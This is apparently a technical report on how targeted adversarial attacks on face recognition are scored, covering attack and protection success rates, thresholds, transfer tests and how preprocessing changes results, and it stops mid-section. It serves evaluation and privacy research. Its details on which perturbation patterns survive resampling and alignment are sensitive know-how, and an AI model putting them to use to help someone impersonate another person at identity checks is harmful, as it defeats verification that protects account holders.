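# Measuring Targeted Attacks on Face Recognition: Attack Success Rate, Rank-1 and Rank-5, and Commercial Confidence Scores

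## How face recognition decides, and what a targeted attack tries to change

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face photographs. Organisations use it to check that people are who they claim to be, for instance when someone opens a bank account remotely or goes through an airport identity check. They also use it to find a person in a stored collection of images. A targeted attack alters a photograph of one person, the source identity, so that the system matches it to a specific other person, the target identity. The image submitted to the system is the probe, and the stored, labelled images are the gallery.

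Researchers score targeted attacks by the share of altered photographs whose similarity to the target passes a threshold, by the target's place in a list of search results, or by the confidence score that a commercial service returns. All three measures depend on comparing two faces, but the same photograph can succeed by one measure and fail by another.

### From a photograph to a decision

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes the usual steps in a deployed system. A detector finds the face and estimates five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth). The system then rotates, scales and shifts the image so that the landmarks fall at fixed positions, and trims it to produce an aligned crop. Together, these steps make up the front end. Many published evaluations skip some of them, which can change the results considerably.

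An attack can take effect as early as detection, because if the detector finds no face, the system has nothing to compare. For that reason, Parlayıcı and colleagues count a missed detection as a success for someone who wants to avoid recognition, but it is a failure for someone who wants to pass as another person.

The crop goes into a neural network, which turns it into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) introduced a widely used training method in *ArcFace*, which uses crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers. They first train the network to classify photographs by person; one of their training sets has 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. The training pulls together the embeddings of one person's photographs and pushes those of different people apart. They then remove the layer that assigns photographs to the training people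 and keep the part that computes embeddings, so the finished system can compare people who were not in the training data.

To compare two embeddings a and b, the system usually takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two embeddings, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Deng and colleagues scale every embedding to a common length, so only the direction matters.

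Three numbers per embedding are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the gallery photograph of the source has the embedding s = (1, 2, 2), the gallery photograph of the target has t = (2, 1, −2), and the altered photograph has p = (2, 2, 1). Each has length 3, so every denominator is 9:

- cos(s, t) = (2 + 2 − 4) / 9 = 0
- cos(p, t) = (4 + 2 − 2) / 9 ≈ 0.44
- cos(p, s) = (2 + 4 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.89

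The source's stored photograph has no similarity to the target. The altered photograph has a similarity of 0.44 to the target but is still much closer to the source.

The system declares that two images show the same person when their similarity is above the match threshold. With a similarity of 0.44, the altered photograph matches the target at a threshold of 0.40 but not at 0.50. Some papers use distance instead of similarity, and two images match when the distance is below the threshold. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the two rules are equivalent because the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

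A threshold means little without its false match rate (FMR), the share of unaltered pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. This report uses the term FMR, as *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) does, but many other papers call it the false acceptance rate (FAR). Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but makes the system reject more legitimate users. The papers on makeup-based privacy tools discussed below mostly use a nominal FMR of 0.01, at which one in a hundred pairs of strangers would match without an attack. That rate is reliable only if the evaluator has calibrated the threshold on such pairs.

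### Checking one person or searching for anyone

Verification is a one-to-one comparison. Someone claims to be person X, and the system compares the probe with the stored image of X and returns yes or no. Identification is a one-to-many comparison. Nobody claims an identity, and the system ranks the whole gallery by similarity to the probe.

The same embeddings serve both tasks, but an attack can succeed at one and fail at the other. In the example above, the altered photograph scores 0.44 against the target, so verification with a threshold of 0.40 accepts it. It scores 0.89 against the source, so a search of a gallery that holds both people ranks the source first and the target second. The attack would count as a success in a paper that measures how often the target's score crosses the threshold or how often the target ranks in the first five, but as a failure in one that measures how often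 the target ranks first.

Searches also differ in whether the operator knows beforehand that the person in the probe is in the gallery. In a closed-set search the person is certain to be there, so the most similar image is always a sensible answer. In an open-set search the person may be absent, but a ranking still puts some image first. The system therefore also needs a threshold, so that it can report no match when no image is similar enough.

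Papers also use "open-set" to mean that the people in the test do not appear in the recogniser's training data. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) uses the term this way. The search in its tests is still closed-set, because the recogniser compares the probe with the gallery and always returns the nearest identity.

### Impersonation and dodging

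Impersonation means raising the altered photograph's similarity to the target above the threshold, so that the system matches them. Dodging means lowering the photograph's similarity to the source below the threshold, so that the system fails to match them.

An altered photograph that matches the target may still match the source, because a face recogniser makes a separate decision for every pair of images. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, gives each picture one label, so a cat picture labelled "dog" is no longer labelled "cat". The example photograph matches both people at a threshold of 0.40. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, call such images multi-identity samples and found some among unaltered photographs too. When they tested altered photographs on recognisers that the attacker could not inspect,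 most of those that succeeded at impersonation failed at dodging, meaning that they still matched the source. Their explanation is that an attack tends to stop soon after the system starts to accept the photograph as the target, which can be well before the system stops accepting it as the source.

The converse fails as well. A photograph whose similarity to everyone is below the threshold has dodged without impersonating anybody.

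Papers use different terms for the people involved. Zhou and colleagues call the source the "attacker" and the target the "victim", and they also call the recogniser under attack the "victim model". Other papers call that recogniser the "target model". Below, "source" and "target" always refer to people.

"Impersonation" covers two different achievements. The privacy tools described below start from the source's own photograph and are designed to keep it recognisable to a human as the source. Yang and colleagues report that older methods typically limit the change to each pixel to 12 or 16 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255; makeup-based tools alter the face more visibly. Kim and colleagues measure how often a newly generated face, which need not resemble the attacker, passes as an enrolled person. A 90% success rate for generated faces therefore does not indicate how often a lightly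 altered photograph of the attacker would pass, even if both results are reported as "impersonation".

### One count, two names

Papers that treat these alterations as a security threat report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet a stated condition. For impersonation, the condition is usually that similarity to the target exceeds the threshold. Papers on privacy tools often report a protection success rate (PSR), which is frequently the same measure.

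The papers differ in who alters the photograph and why. Zhou and colleagues describe a wrongdoer who wants to be taken for someone else and to escape being identified. Yang and colleagues describe an ordinary social media user who does not want an unauthorised company to identify the pictures, so they use "successful protection" for what Zhou and colleagues call a successful attack.

ASR and PSR differ little as terms, as one set of figures shows. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented AMT-GAN, a tool that transfers makeup from a reference picture on to the user's photograph so that recognisers misidentify the user as a chosen target. The paper reported ASRs of 76.96%, 35.13%, 16.62% and 50.71% against four recognisers on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues,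 2025) reprints the same four figures as PSR.

Yang and colleagues argue for aiming a privacy tool at a chosen target because a photograph altered without one may match a stranger, whose privacy then suffers. Using a target who has agreed, or a computer-generated face, avoids this. Salar and colleagues raise the same concern about real targets and test a synthetic one.

The name PSR can still mislead. A user who wants to stay unidentified needs dodging, which a PSR that counts matches to the target does not measure. At a threshold of 0.40, the example photograph would count as "protected" even though the system still matched it to its owner. Privacy papers also differ in what they count, so the stated success condition is a better guide than the abbreviation. Yang and colleagues define success by search order, requiring some image of a target to be closer to the probe than every gallery image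 of the source. The example photograph fails this condition. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports a "dodging success rate", a name that identifies the task.

### Testing on a model the attacker has not seen

In the white-box setting, an attacker knows a recogniser's structure and parameters and can adjust a photograph directly against it. An attacker without that knowledge is working in the black-box setting. Some black-box attacks send the system many images and learn from the scores it returns, but Hu and colleagues point out that someone posting a photograph does not know which network a third party is running. The attacker then has to rely on transfer, preparing the image on surrogate models that are open to inspection and hoping that the effect carries over to the unknown network.

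The standard test of transfer uses four publicly available recognisers: IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Researchers use three of them to prepare the altered photographs, test the photographs on the fourth, and repeat this until each model has been held out. Many papers then average the four success rates. The table gives Salar and colleagues' descriptions of the models and, in the last column, Hu and colleagues' results on CelebA-HQ.

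| Model | Network | Input in pixels | Recognition accuracy on CelebA-HQ | ASR of AMT-GAN with this model held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | ResNet-152 | 112 × 112 | 90.70% | 35.13% |
| IRSE50 | ResNet-50 | 112 × 112 | 90.80% | 76.96% |
| MobileFace | MobileFaceNet, a small network for phones | 112 × 112 | 83.00% | 50.71% |
| FaceNet | InceptionResnet | 160 × 160 | 91.20% | 16.62% |

The average of the last column is 44.9%, which isn't representative of any of the four cases. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace all build on ArcFace and share an input size, so when one of them is held out, the surrogates still include two similar models. When FaceNet is held out, they include none. Of the six attacks that Hu and colleagues compared on CelebA-HQ, five did worst against FaceNet. Parlayıcı and colleagues attribute part of the apparent transfer between models to the shared input size alone, so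 attacks may seem to generalise partly because the image is resized the same way for both models.

Model names do not fully identify the models, either. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) takes its pre-trained copies from three public code libraries: one for IRSE50 and MobileFace, one for IR152, and one for FaceNet. Anyone repeating a test should record which copy they used.

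More seriously, success on a held-out member of this group may not predict success on other recognisers. The four models date from 2016 to 2019. Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested photographs altered in the usual way on three newer recognisers that had played no part in the preparation. With aligned crops throughout, MI-FGSM, a common baseline attack, had a dodging rate of 24.4% on the held-out standard model and 1.9% on the newer models. For a stronger attack of the team's own design, the rates were 86.0% and 35.1%. These dodging results may not carry over to impersonation, but they are a good reason to read a leave-one-out figure as a measure of transfer within a small, well-studied group.

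The photographs in these tests mostly come from a few public datasets:

- LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) has 13,233 images of 5,749 people and is a long-standing benchmark for verification.
- CelebA-HQ is a high-resolution version of the CelebA collection, with 30,000 images. Hu and colleagues chose 1,000 of them, each of a different person, and later papers follow that choice.
- LADN is a makeup dataset with 333 images of faces without makeup and 302 with it. The usual test takes 332 of the faces without makeup.
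- FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) is a set of high-quality face photographs without identity labels, so an evaluator cannot use labels to find a second picture of the same person.

On CelebA-HQ and LADN, Hu and colleagues divide the test photographs into four groups and aim every photograph in a group at the same target. In this design, a success rate over 1,000 source photographs covers only four targets.

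## Attack success rate in one-to-one matching

For impersonation, the attack success rate over N attempts is

ASR = (100% / N) × Σᵢ 1[cos(pᵢ, tᵢ) > τ]

Here pᵢ is the embedding of the altered photograph in attempt i, tᵢ is the embedding of a photograph of the target, and τ is the match threshold. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of successes. For dodging, the evaluator replaces tᵢ with the embedding of a photograph of the source and counts similarities below τ.

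The table gives invented similarities for ten source–target pairs, before and after an attacker alters the source's photograph.

| Pair | Similarity to target before | Similarity to target after | Match at 0.30 | Match at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.12 | no | no |
| B | 0.11 | 0.18 | no | no |
| C | −0.05 | 0.22 | no | no |
| D | 0.08 | 0.26 | no | no |
| E | 0.14 | 0.29 | no | no |
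| F | 0.05 | 0.33 | yes | no |
| G | 0.34 | 0.38 | yes | no |
| H | 0.10 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| I | 0.19 | 0.47 | yes | yes |
| J | 0.21 | 0.55 | yes | yes |

At a threshold of 0.30, five of the ten altered photographs match, so the ASR is 50%. At 0.40, the same photographs and embeddings produce only three matches, so the ASR is 30%. The ASR also doesn't measure how far each match exceeds the threshold. Pair F exceeds 0.30 by 0.03 and pair J exceeds it by 0.25, but each adds ten percentage points.

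Le and Woo (2026) test their privacy tool, MAP, in *Machine Pareidolia*. MAP changes the expression on a face, for instance to surprise, so that recognisers match the photograph to a chosen target. On IR152 with one target, the success rate was 95.4% at the threshold for a 10% false match rate, 80.3% at 1% and 60.5% at 0.1%.

### What counts as one attempt

N can be the number of images, source–target pairs or comparisons. These numbers are equal when each altered photograph has one target and the evaluator compares it with one picture of that target, but they differ when the evaluator has several.

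Suppose an evaluator compares each of three altered photographs with nine pictures of its target, and the photographs match nine, five and one of them. The result depends on the rule:

- If every comparison counts, there are 15 matches in 27, or 56%.
- If a photograph succeeds by matching at least one picture, the rate is 100%.
- If a photograph has to match all nine pictures, the rate is 33%.

In *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) calculate the share of the target's photographs that each altered image matches. This share estimates how often the attack would work on a system that stores a single picture of the target, unknown to the attacker.

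The at-least-one rule suits a system that stores all nine pictures and accepts anyone who matches any of them. Such a system also gives every stranger with an unaltered photograph nine chances to match, so it needs a higher threshold to keep the same FMR. Parlayıcı and colleagues allowed for this by calibrating the threshold for each gallery size in a dodging test on 142 people, each with one to nine other photographs. They counted a success only if the altered photograph matched none of the person's others.

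An attacker may also try several targets. Yang and colleagues compared their method, TIP-IM, with older ones that aim at one target at a time. They let the older methods try targets from a set of ten and reported the best result. This is reasonable for comparison with a method that may choose any of the ten, but it does not measure success against one named person. If an attack had an independent 20% chance with each of ten targets, and the evaluator took the best outcome for each photograph, the reported success rate would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

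*A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies images meant to match several people at once. If an image matches one of two intended people, it scores 50% if the evaluator counts comparisons, 100% if either match is enough, and 0% if both must match. In one test, the researchers made an "average face" from photographs of 50 people and tried it on 108 others. The best result was 39.44%, against InsightFace, a recogniser trained by the ArcFace method. They describe this figure as the share of users whom the image matched, whereas an ASR is usually the share of images that worked.

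### Scoring on a fresh photograph of the target

An attacker usually alters the photograph using a particular picture of the target. An evaluator who scores the attack against that same picture assumes that the system stores it.

In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters. They used 158 people from LFW as sources and 158 from CelebA as targets, with ten photographs of each person. They prepared 1,580 altered images, using one picture of the target for each. They then compared each image with the target's nine other pictures, for a total of 14,220 comparisons. They call this the gray-box setting because the attacker has the recogniser but does not know which picture the system stores. SGADV is their own attack, and the other four are standard attacks they adapted from image classification.

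| Attack | FaceNet, same picture | FaceNet, fresh pictures | InsightFace, same picture | InsightFace, fresh pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.04% | 22.71% | 73.10% | 29.11% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 11.72% | 100% | 11.19% |
| CW | 100% | 10.72% | 100% | 10.58% |
| PGD | 100% | 17.28% | 100% | 15.15% |
| SGADV | 100% | 98.74% | 100% | 93.23% |

Four of the five attacks succeed 100% of the time on the picture the attacker used, so that test can't be used to rank them. On new pictures, SGADV's success rate drops only slightly, while the other three fall below 20%. FGSM has the lowest success rate of the five on the attacker's picture but the highest of the standard attacks on new ones.

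The difference comes from how far below the threshold each attack's images score. Wang and colleagues measure dissimilarity, where a lower number means more similar faces, and FaceNet accepts a pair at or below 0.2967. PGD's images had a dissimilarity of 0.2834 to the picture the attacker used, barely below the threshold, and their dissimilarity to a different picture of the same person was often above it. SGADV's images had a dissimilarity of 0.0032 to the picture the attacker used.

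Both papers print a formula for this measure that rises with cosine similarity, but their rule accepts low values, so anyone who reuses the measure should not copy the formula. The formula (1 − cos) / 2 fits the rule, and with it FaceNet's threshold corresponds to a cosine of about 0.41.

In 2024 Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a newer attack and a third recogniser, CurricularFace. The attack success rate was 100% on the picture the attacker used and between 93.23% and 98.74% on new pictures. For images meant for more than one person, the rate was also 100% on the pictures the attacker used, but fell to between 88.51% and 91.83% on new ones.

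Recognisers sometimes reject genuine photographs of the target, so even an attack image that the recogniser could not tell from the target's own photograph would succeed less than 100% of the time on new photographs. Wang and colleagues set each threshold at the equal error rate (EER), where the share of genuine pairs rejected equals the share of strangers accepted. InsightFace's EER was 6.23%, and adding it to SGADV's success rate of 93.23% gives 99.46%. For FaceNet the sum is 99.94%. SGADV's success rate was therefore close to the highest possible on both recognisers, but readers can see this only if the paper also reports the rejection rate for genuine photographs.

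In these tests the attacker works directly on the recogniser under test, so the results are not comparable with leave-one-out figures such as those for AMT-GAN. Yang and colleagues prepared images with one picture of each target, put the target's remaining pictures in the gallery, and tested on recognisers they had not used in the preparation.

### Which attempts stay in the denominator

Some pairs match before anyone alters a photograph. Pair G in the first table has a similarity of 0.34 before alteration, so at a threshold of 0.30 it counts as a success that the attack did not cause. The evaluator can keep the pair and report 5 in 10 (50%) alongside the 10% match rate before alteration, or drop it and report 4 in 9 (44%) as the share of non-matching pairs that the attack turned into matches.

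Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Dropping pairs also makes the denominator depend on the recogniser and threshold. For example, pair G is dropped at a threshold of 0.30 but counted at 0.40. Keeping every pair and reporting the unaltered rate avoids this.

For dodging, the equivalent problem is a photograph that the system already fails to match to the person in it. In a test on a commercial search service, Yang and colleagues checked that the service ranked the right person first for all 20 unaltered probes, so any later failure to do so was a change from that baseline.

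Many dodging tests compare the altered photograph with the one it was made from. A photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the dodging rate without alteration is zero by construction. But as Parlayıcı and colleagues point out, a deployed system compares a probe with other photographs of the person. Some genuine pairs fail to match in those comparisons even without an attack, and the evaluator has to report how many.

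Missed detections also belong in the denominator. Suppose the detector finds no face in the altered photographs of pairs A and B. A missed detection counts as a failed impersonation, so the ASR at 0.30 remains 5 in 10. If the evaluation script skips files without a detected face, the ASR rises to 5 in 8, or 62.5%.

For dodging, a missed detection counts as a success. If the detector misses the face in two of ten photographs and four of the other eight no longer match the source, the correct dodging rate is 6 in 10, or 60%. A script that skips the two missed photographs gives 4 in 8, or 50%. Skipping them understates the success rate for dodging and overstates it for impersonation. Readers can recalculate both rates if researchers publish the number of missed detections.

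### The success rate without an attack

Le and Woo include unaltered photographs in their main results, so readers can see how much of each success rate the attack produced. They tested impersonation with the usual leave-one-out test, using four targets and thresholds at a nominal FMR of 1%, and report the results as PSR.

The table gives the reported CelebA-HQ figures for selected methods, with the mean across the four recognisers added. Adv-Makeup is an older tool that paints eyeshadow on to the face.

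| Method | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 7.29% | 3.80% | 1.08% | 12.68% | 6.2% |
| Adv-Makeup | 21.95% | 9.48% | 1.37% | 22.00% | 13.7% |
| PGD | 36.87% | 20.68% | 1.85% | 43.99% | 25.8% |
| AMT-GAN | 76.96% | 35.13% | 16.62% | 50.71% | 44.9% |
| TIP-IM | 54.40% | 37.23% | 40.74% | 48.72% | 45.3% |
| MAP | 93.30% | 78.98% | 72.35% | 92.50% | 84.3% |

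At that FMR, about 1% of unaltered photographs should match their assigned target. FaceNet is close to that, but MobileFace matches 12.68%. Part of the excess may come from the threshold, since Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the values many papers reuse accept 2.3% to 5.4% of unaltered pairs when recognisers receive whole photographs. The small number of targets may also contribute, because each target accounts for a large share of the pairs, and a target whose embedding is unusually close to those of many other faces would match many sources.

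Adv-Makeup raised the attack success rate over that of unaltered photographs by 14.7 percentage points on IRSE50 and 9.3 on MobileFace, though its success rates on the two models were nearly identical, at 21.95% and 22.00%. On FaceNet, Adv-Makeup and PGD had almost no effect, each raising the rate by less than one percentage point.

Subtraction gives only the net change, because an alteration can also break a match that existed before. A gain of ten percentage points might combine twelve points of new matches with two points of lost ones. An evaluator who scores each pair before and after alteration can report both numbers.

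### Averages over recognisers, targets and datasets

PGD has a mean success rate of 25.8% but barely works on FaceNet. TIP-IM and AMT-GAN have almost the same mean, but TIP-IM's results range from 37.23% to 54.40% and AMT-GAN's from 16.62% to 76.96%. On these figures, TIP-IM is the better choice for someone who doesn't know which recogniser will process the photograph and wants to avoid a very poor result.

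Parlayıcı and colleagues test statistical significance separately for each of the four recognisers, because an average across all four can hide the fact that one shows no effect. They use McNemar's test, which depends only on the photographs whose outcome differs between the two conditions.

An average over targets can mislead in the same way. Suppose an attack uses the same number of photographs for each of four targets, and succeeds with every photograph for three of them and none for the fourth. Its ASR is 75%, the same as for an attack that succeeds three times in four with every target. A single easy or difficult target can change a four-target result by up to 25 percentage points. Le and Woo's table combines the four targets, so readers can't check whether this happened.

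An average over several datasets depends on how the datasets are weighted. AMT-GAN's overall average in Le and Woo's table is 52.84%, which weights the results on CelebA-HQ and LADN equally. AMT-GAN did better on LADN, which contributes only 332 photographs compared with 1,000 from CelebA-HQ, so weighting by the number of photographs lowers the average to 48.8%.

### The counterpart in the ISO standard

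Testing laboratories use a related measure from ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing how biometric systems withstand presentation attacks. In such an attack, someone presents a fake or altered biometric characteristic, such as an artificial fingerprint, to the sensor. For full-system tests of verification, the second edition, ISO/IEC (2023), defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) as the proportion of impostor attack presentations of one "species" that the system accepts. A species is a set of attack instruments made by the same method. The corresponding measure for dodging is the concealer attack presentation reject rate.

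IAPAR, like the ASR of one attack method on one recogniser, is the number of acceptances divided by the number of attempts. But ISO/IEC limit the standard to attacks at the capture device, so it would cover a print of an altered image held up to the camera, but not the same image uploaded to a website or fed straight into a network.

IAPAR also covers the whole system, including any fake detector, whereas the ASR in most papers covers only the comparison of two images. A printed photograph could fail at the camera or the fake detector even if the original file had a high ASR. Evaluators should therefore not present an ASR from image files as an IAPAR.

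Some of the standard's counting rules are still useful for image files. ISO/IEC allow one attack presentation to be a single attempt or a transaction of several attempts, so the tester has to specify which. They also define separate rates for attacks that produce no usable sample or no response, and missed detections would be counted there.

The standard requires separate results for each species of attack rather than an average, and gives an example with ten species. One system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. Another detects 85% of the attacks from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. The standard therefore includes a version of IAPAR for the most successful species at a given level of attacker capability. The user of a privacy tool needs to know a different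 worst case, which is the recogniser against which the tool performs worst.

The 2023 edition added a relative IAPAR, which is the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate at a fixed threshold. A system can lower its IAPAR by rejecting more people, but rejecting more legitimate users raises the false reject rate in the sum. The sums for SGADV above use similar arithmetic, although its images were files, which the standard does not cover. These sums show that InsightFace's apparent advantage over FaceNet came almost entirely from rejecting more genuine photographs.

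## What image the recogniser is given

An attack's success rate depends on how the evaluation code turns each image file into the network's input. A photograph may be 256 or 1,024 pixels wide, while three of the four recognisers in the standard test take 112 by 112 pixels, so the code has to shrink the photograph and may also crop it. How much of the photograph it keeps can change the success rate on the same files by tens of percentage points.

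### Three front ends

The simplest front end resizes the whole photograph to the network's input size. The input then includes the background and shoulders as well as the face, and the size of the face depends on how the photographer framed the shot.

Other evaluations first crop the image to the face. A detector returns a rectangle around the face, called a bounding box, and the code cuts it out and resizes it. This removes most of the background, but a tilted head stays tilted, and the size of the face in the resized image depends on how tightly the detector draws its boxes.

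Deployed systems generally use an aligned crop. The code calculates the rotation, scaling and shift that bring the five landmarks as close as possible to five fixed positions, known as a template, then cuts out a square of the network's input size.

The usual 112-pixel template places the eyes about 35 pixels apart, however large the face was in the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues used FFHQ photographs 256 pixels wide. Resizing the whole photograph shrinks all 256 pixels to 112, whereas alignment shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to the same size. Alignment therefore makes the face 1.28 times larger than resizing does, and its crop covers about 61% of the photograph's area.

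### What published evaluations used

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined the evaluations of thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026. Most commonly, the evaluations resized the whole photograph, though Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no deployed system that does so.

| Front end in the evaluation | Methods |
|---|---|
| Alignment to a template | TIP-IM |
| Bounding box | AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect, Protego, Salar and colleagues' method |
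| Whole photograph | Adv-Makeup, DiffAM, Adv-Diffusion, GIFT, TCA², DiffPrivate, DiffProtect |
| Not documented | Adv-CPG |

Some of these entries are less certain. GIFT and TCA² have no public evaluation script, so their classification is based on the attack code, and Adv-CPG has no public code at all. Adv-Makeup resized whole images, but the faces in its dataset were already aligned. Salar and colleagues' code crops to a bounding box for impersonation but uses the whole photograph for dodging.

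CLIP2Protect's code scores a cropped image but saves the uncropped one as the protected photograph, so the reported score was not measured on the file a user would post.

TIP-IM and Adv-Makeup are the earliest of the thirteen. For TIP-IM, Yang and colleagues detected each face with the widely used detector MTCNN, aligned it, cropped it to 112 by 112 pixels and changed only that area.

The survey and most of the measurements below come from a recent preprint, and no independent group appears to have replicated or challenged them yet. The team has a stake in the results because it developed SSM-Attack, one of the attacks it tests. SSM-Attack decides how much to change each pixel and concentrates the changes on the face. The team recorded some predictions before running the tests and reports failed predictions as well as successful ones.

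### Why a pattern weakens on another grid

Resizing calculates each output pixel from a few input pixels around a sampling position. These positions form the resampling grid, and they are about 2.3 pixels apart when 256 pixels are reduced to 112. An attacker who prepares a photograph using one particular resize tunes the changes to how that grid samples the image.

Suppose an attack changes the brightness of a row of pixels by +8, −8, +8, −8 and so on. A resize that keeps every second pixel leaves a change of +8 everywhere if it starts with the first pixel, or −8 everywhere if it starts with the second. A resize that averages neighbouring pixels cancels the change. A coarser pattern, such as +8 for twenty pixels and then −8 for twenty, survives all three resizes almost unchanged.

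Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel, or about 1.14 pixels of the photograph, without changing the scale or content. The table gives the dodging rates of MI-FGSM, the common baseline attack, on 200 photographs for each held-out recogniser.

| Recogniser | Original grid | Grid moved by half an output pixel |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 10.5% |
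| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 3.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 5.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 36.5% |

Shifting the image by an amount too small for a person to notice removes most of the attack's effect on three of the four recognisers. It removes less on the fourth, FaceNet, which takes 160-pixel inputs. FaceNet's pixel grid never matched the one the surrogate models used, so the photographs were less closely tuned to it.

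SSM-Attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any recogniser in the same test. Most of its pattern is coarse, while most of MI-FGSM's is fine. This difference matters more than the algorithm itself, because when the team limited MI-FGSM to coarse patterns, its average loss from the half-pixel shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2.

Coarse patterns are sensitive to scale. SSM-Attack's dodging rate on IR152 was 95.3% when the face was at the same scale in the aligned crop as in the resized whole photograph. The rate fell to 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger in the crop, as it is in a normal aligned crop of an FFHQ photograph, and to 52.3% when it was 1.47 times larger.

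The team introduced the alignment steps one at a time, recalibrating the threshold after each, to find out which ones change the dodging rate. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Step added | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| New resampling grid and scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmarks from the altered photograph | +1.8 | +3.8 |

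Resampling has the largest effect for both attacks, though the size of each step's effect depends partly on the order of the steps. Little of the loss comes from cropping away altered pixels outside the face.

### The same files through two front ends

In their main test, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored each finished file twice, as a whole photograph and as an aligned crop. They used 1,000 FFHQ photographs for each held-out recogniser and set a separate threshold for each front end at a 1% false match rate. Averaged over the four recognisers, MI-FGSM's dodging rate fell from 54.8% on whole photographs to 24.4% on aligned crops, and SSM-Attack's fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

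The result holds under several changes to the test. With RetinaFace instead of MTCNN as the detector, the aligned rates were 25.2% and 84.5%. On 150 photographs from CelebA-HQ, MI-FGSM's rate fell from 72.3% to 34.3% and SSM-Attack's from 97.8% to 89.3%. When the team compared the altered CelebA-HQ photographs with other pictures of the same people, MI-FGSM's rate still fell by 27.5 points.

MI-FGSM's success rate fell, but the size of the drop is less certain. In the main run, the team gave FaceNet, one of the surrogate models, inputs with the wrong normalisation. This weakened FaceNet's influence and tied the attack more closely to the grid that the other models share. When the team regenerated the photographs with the correct preprocessing for every surrogate, the attack lost 36% of its original success rate instead of 56%.

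TIP-IM moved in the opposite direction. Its average dodging rate rose from 17.8% on whole photographs to 42.9% on aligned crops. The rate rose on all four recognisers, and on MobileFace it went from 5.7% to 46.3%. The team had predicted before the test that TIP-IM would do worse on whole photographs, because it alters the aligned crop and then pastes the result back into the photograph, so its pattern is tuned to the aligned grid.

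This changes the ranking of attacks as well as their scores. The next table compares TIP-IM with MI-FGSM and two of its variants, using 300 photographs for each held-out recogniser. The MI-FGSM figures differ from those above because they come from the regenerated photographs.

| Attack | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
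| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

On whole photographs, TIP-IM is last by 42.4 points and looks nearly useless. On aligned crops it beats MI-FGSM and comes close to TI-FGSM.

TIP-IM could change each pixel by at most 12 brightness steps, compared with 16 for the other methods, but it ran for twice as many iterations. The team's version also differs from the published one in its targets and its number of surrogate models, so neither rate can be used to check Yang and colleagues' own results. The comparison does show that an evaluation on whole photographs can give a method a lower score because it was designed for the front end that deployed systems use.

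The team predicted that results for bounding boxes would fall between those for whole photographs and aligned crops, but they did not. It scored 300 photographs, altered through the whole-photograph resize, on three newer recognisers. The last column uses only the detector, alignment code and recogniser of InsightFace, an open-source face recognition library.

| Newer recogniser | Whole photograph | Bounding box | Aligned crop | InsightFace's own front end |
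|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| MobileFaceNet | 74.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-100 | 46.3% | 9.3% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

Cropping to a box reduced the dodging rate about as much as alignment did on two recognisers and more on MobileFaceNet, so results obtained with bounding boxes can't be taken as roughly what alignment would give. The last column also makes it unlikely that a quirk in the team's alignment code caused the main finding. Aligned crops of 112, 128 and 160 pixels gave similar losses, so the exact output size doesn't matter much.

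Absolute rates are harder to reproduce. When the team repeated this experiment on a second machine with different software versions, some rates changed by up to 6.3 points, although every loss in the first run was still a loss in the second. A difference of a few points between two papers' figures for the same attack may therefore be due only to their hardware and software.

### Impersonation gave a different result

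The losses above are all for dodging. For impersonation, Parlayıcı and colleagues tested two makeup tools, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, the second of which uses a diffusion model to transfer the makeup. At the thresholds that many papers copy from one another, both seemed to do worse on aligned crops, AMT-GAN by 12.8 points and DiffAM by 5.7.

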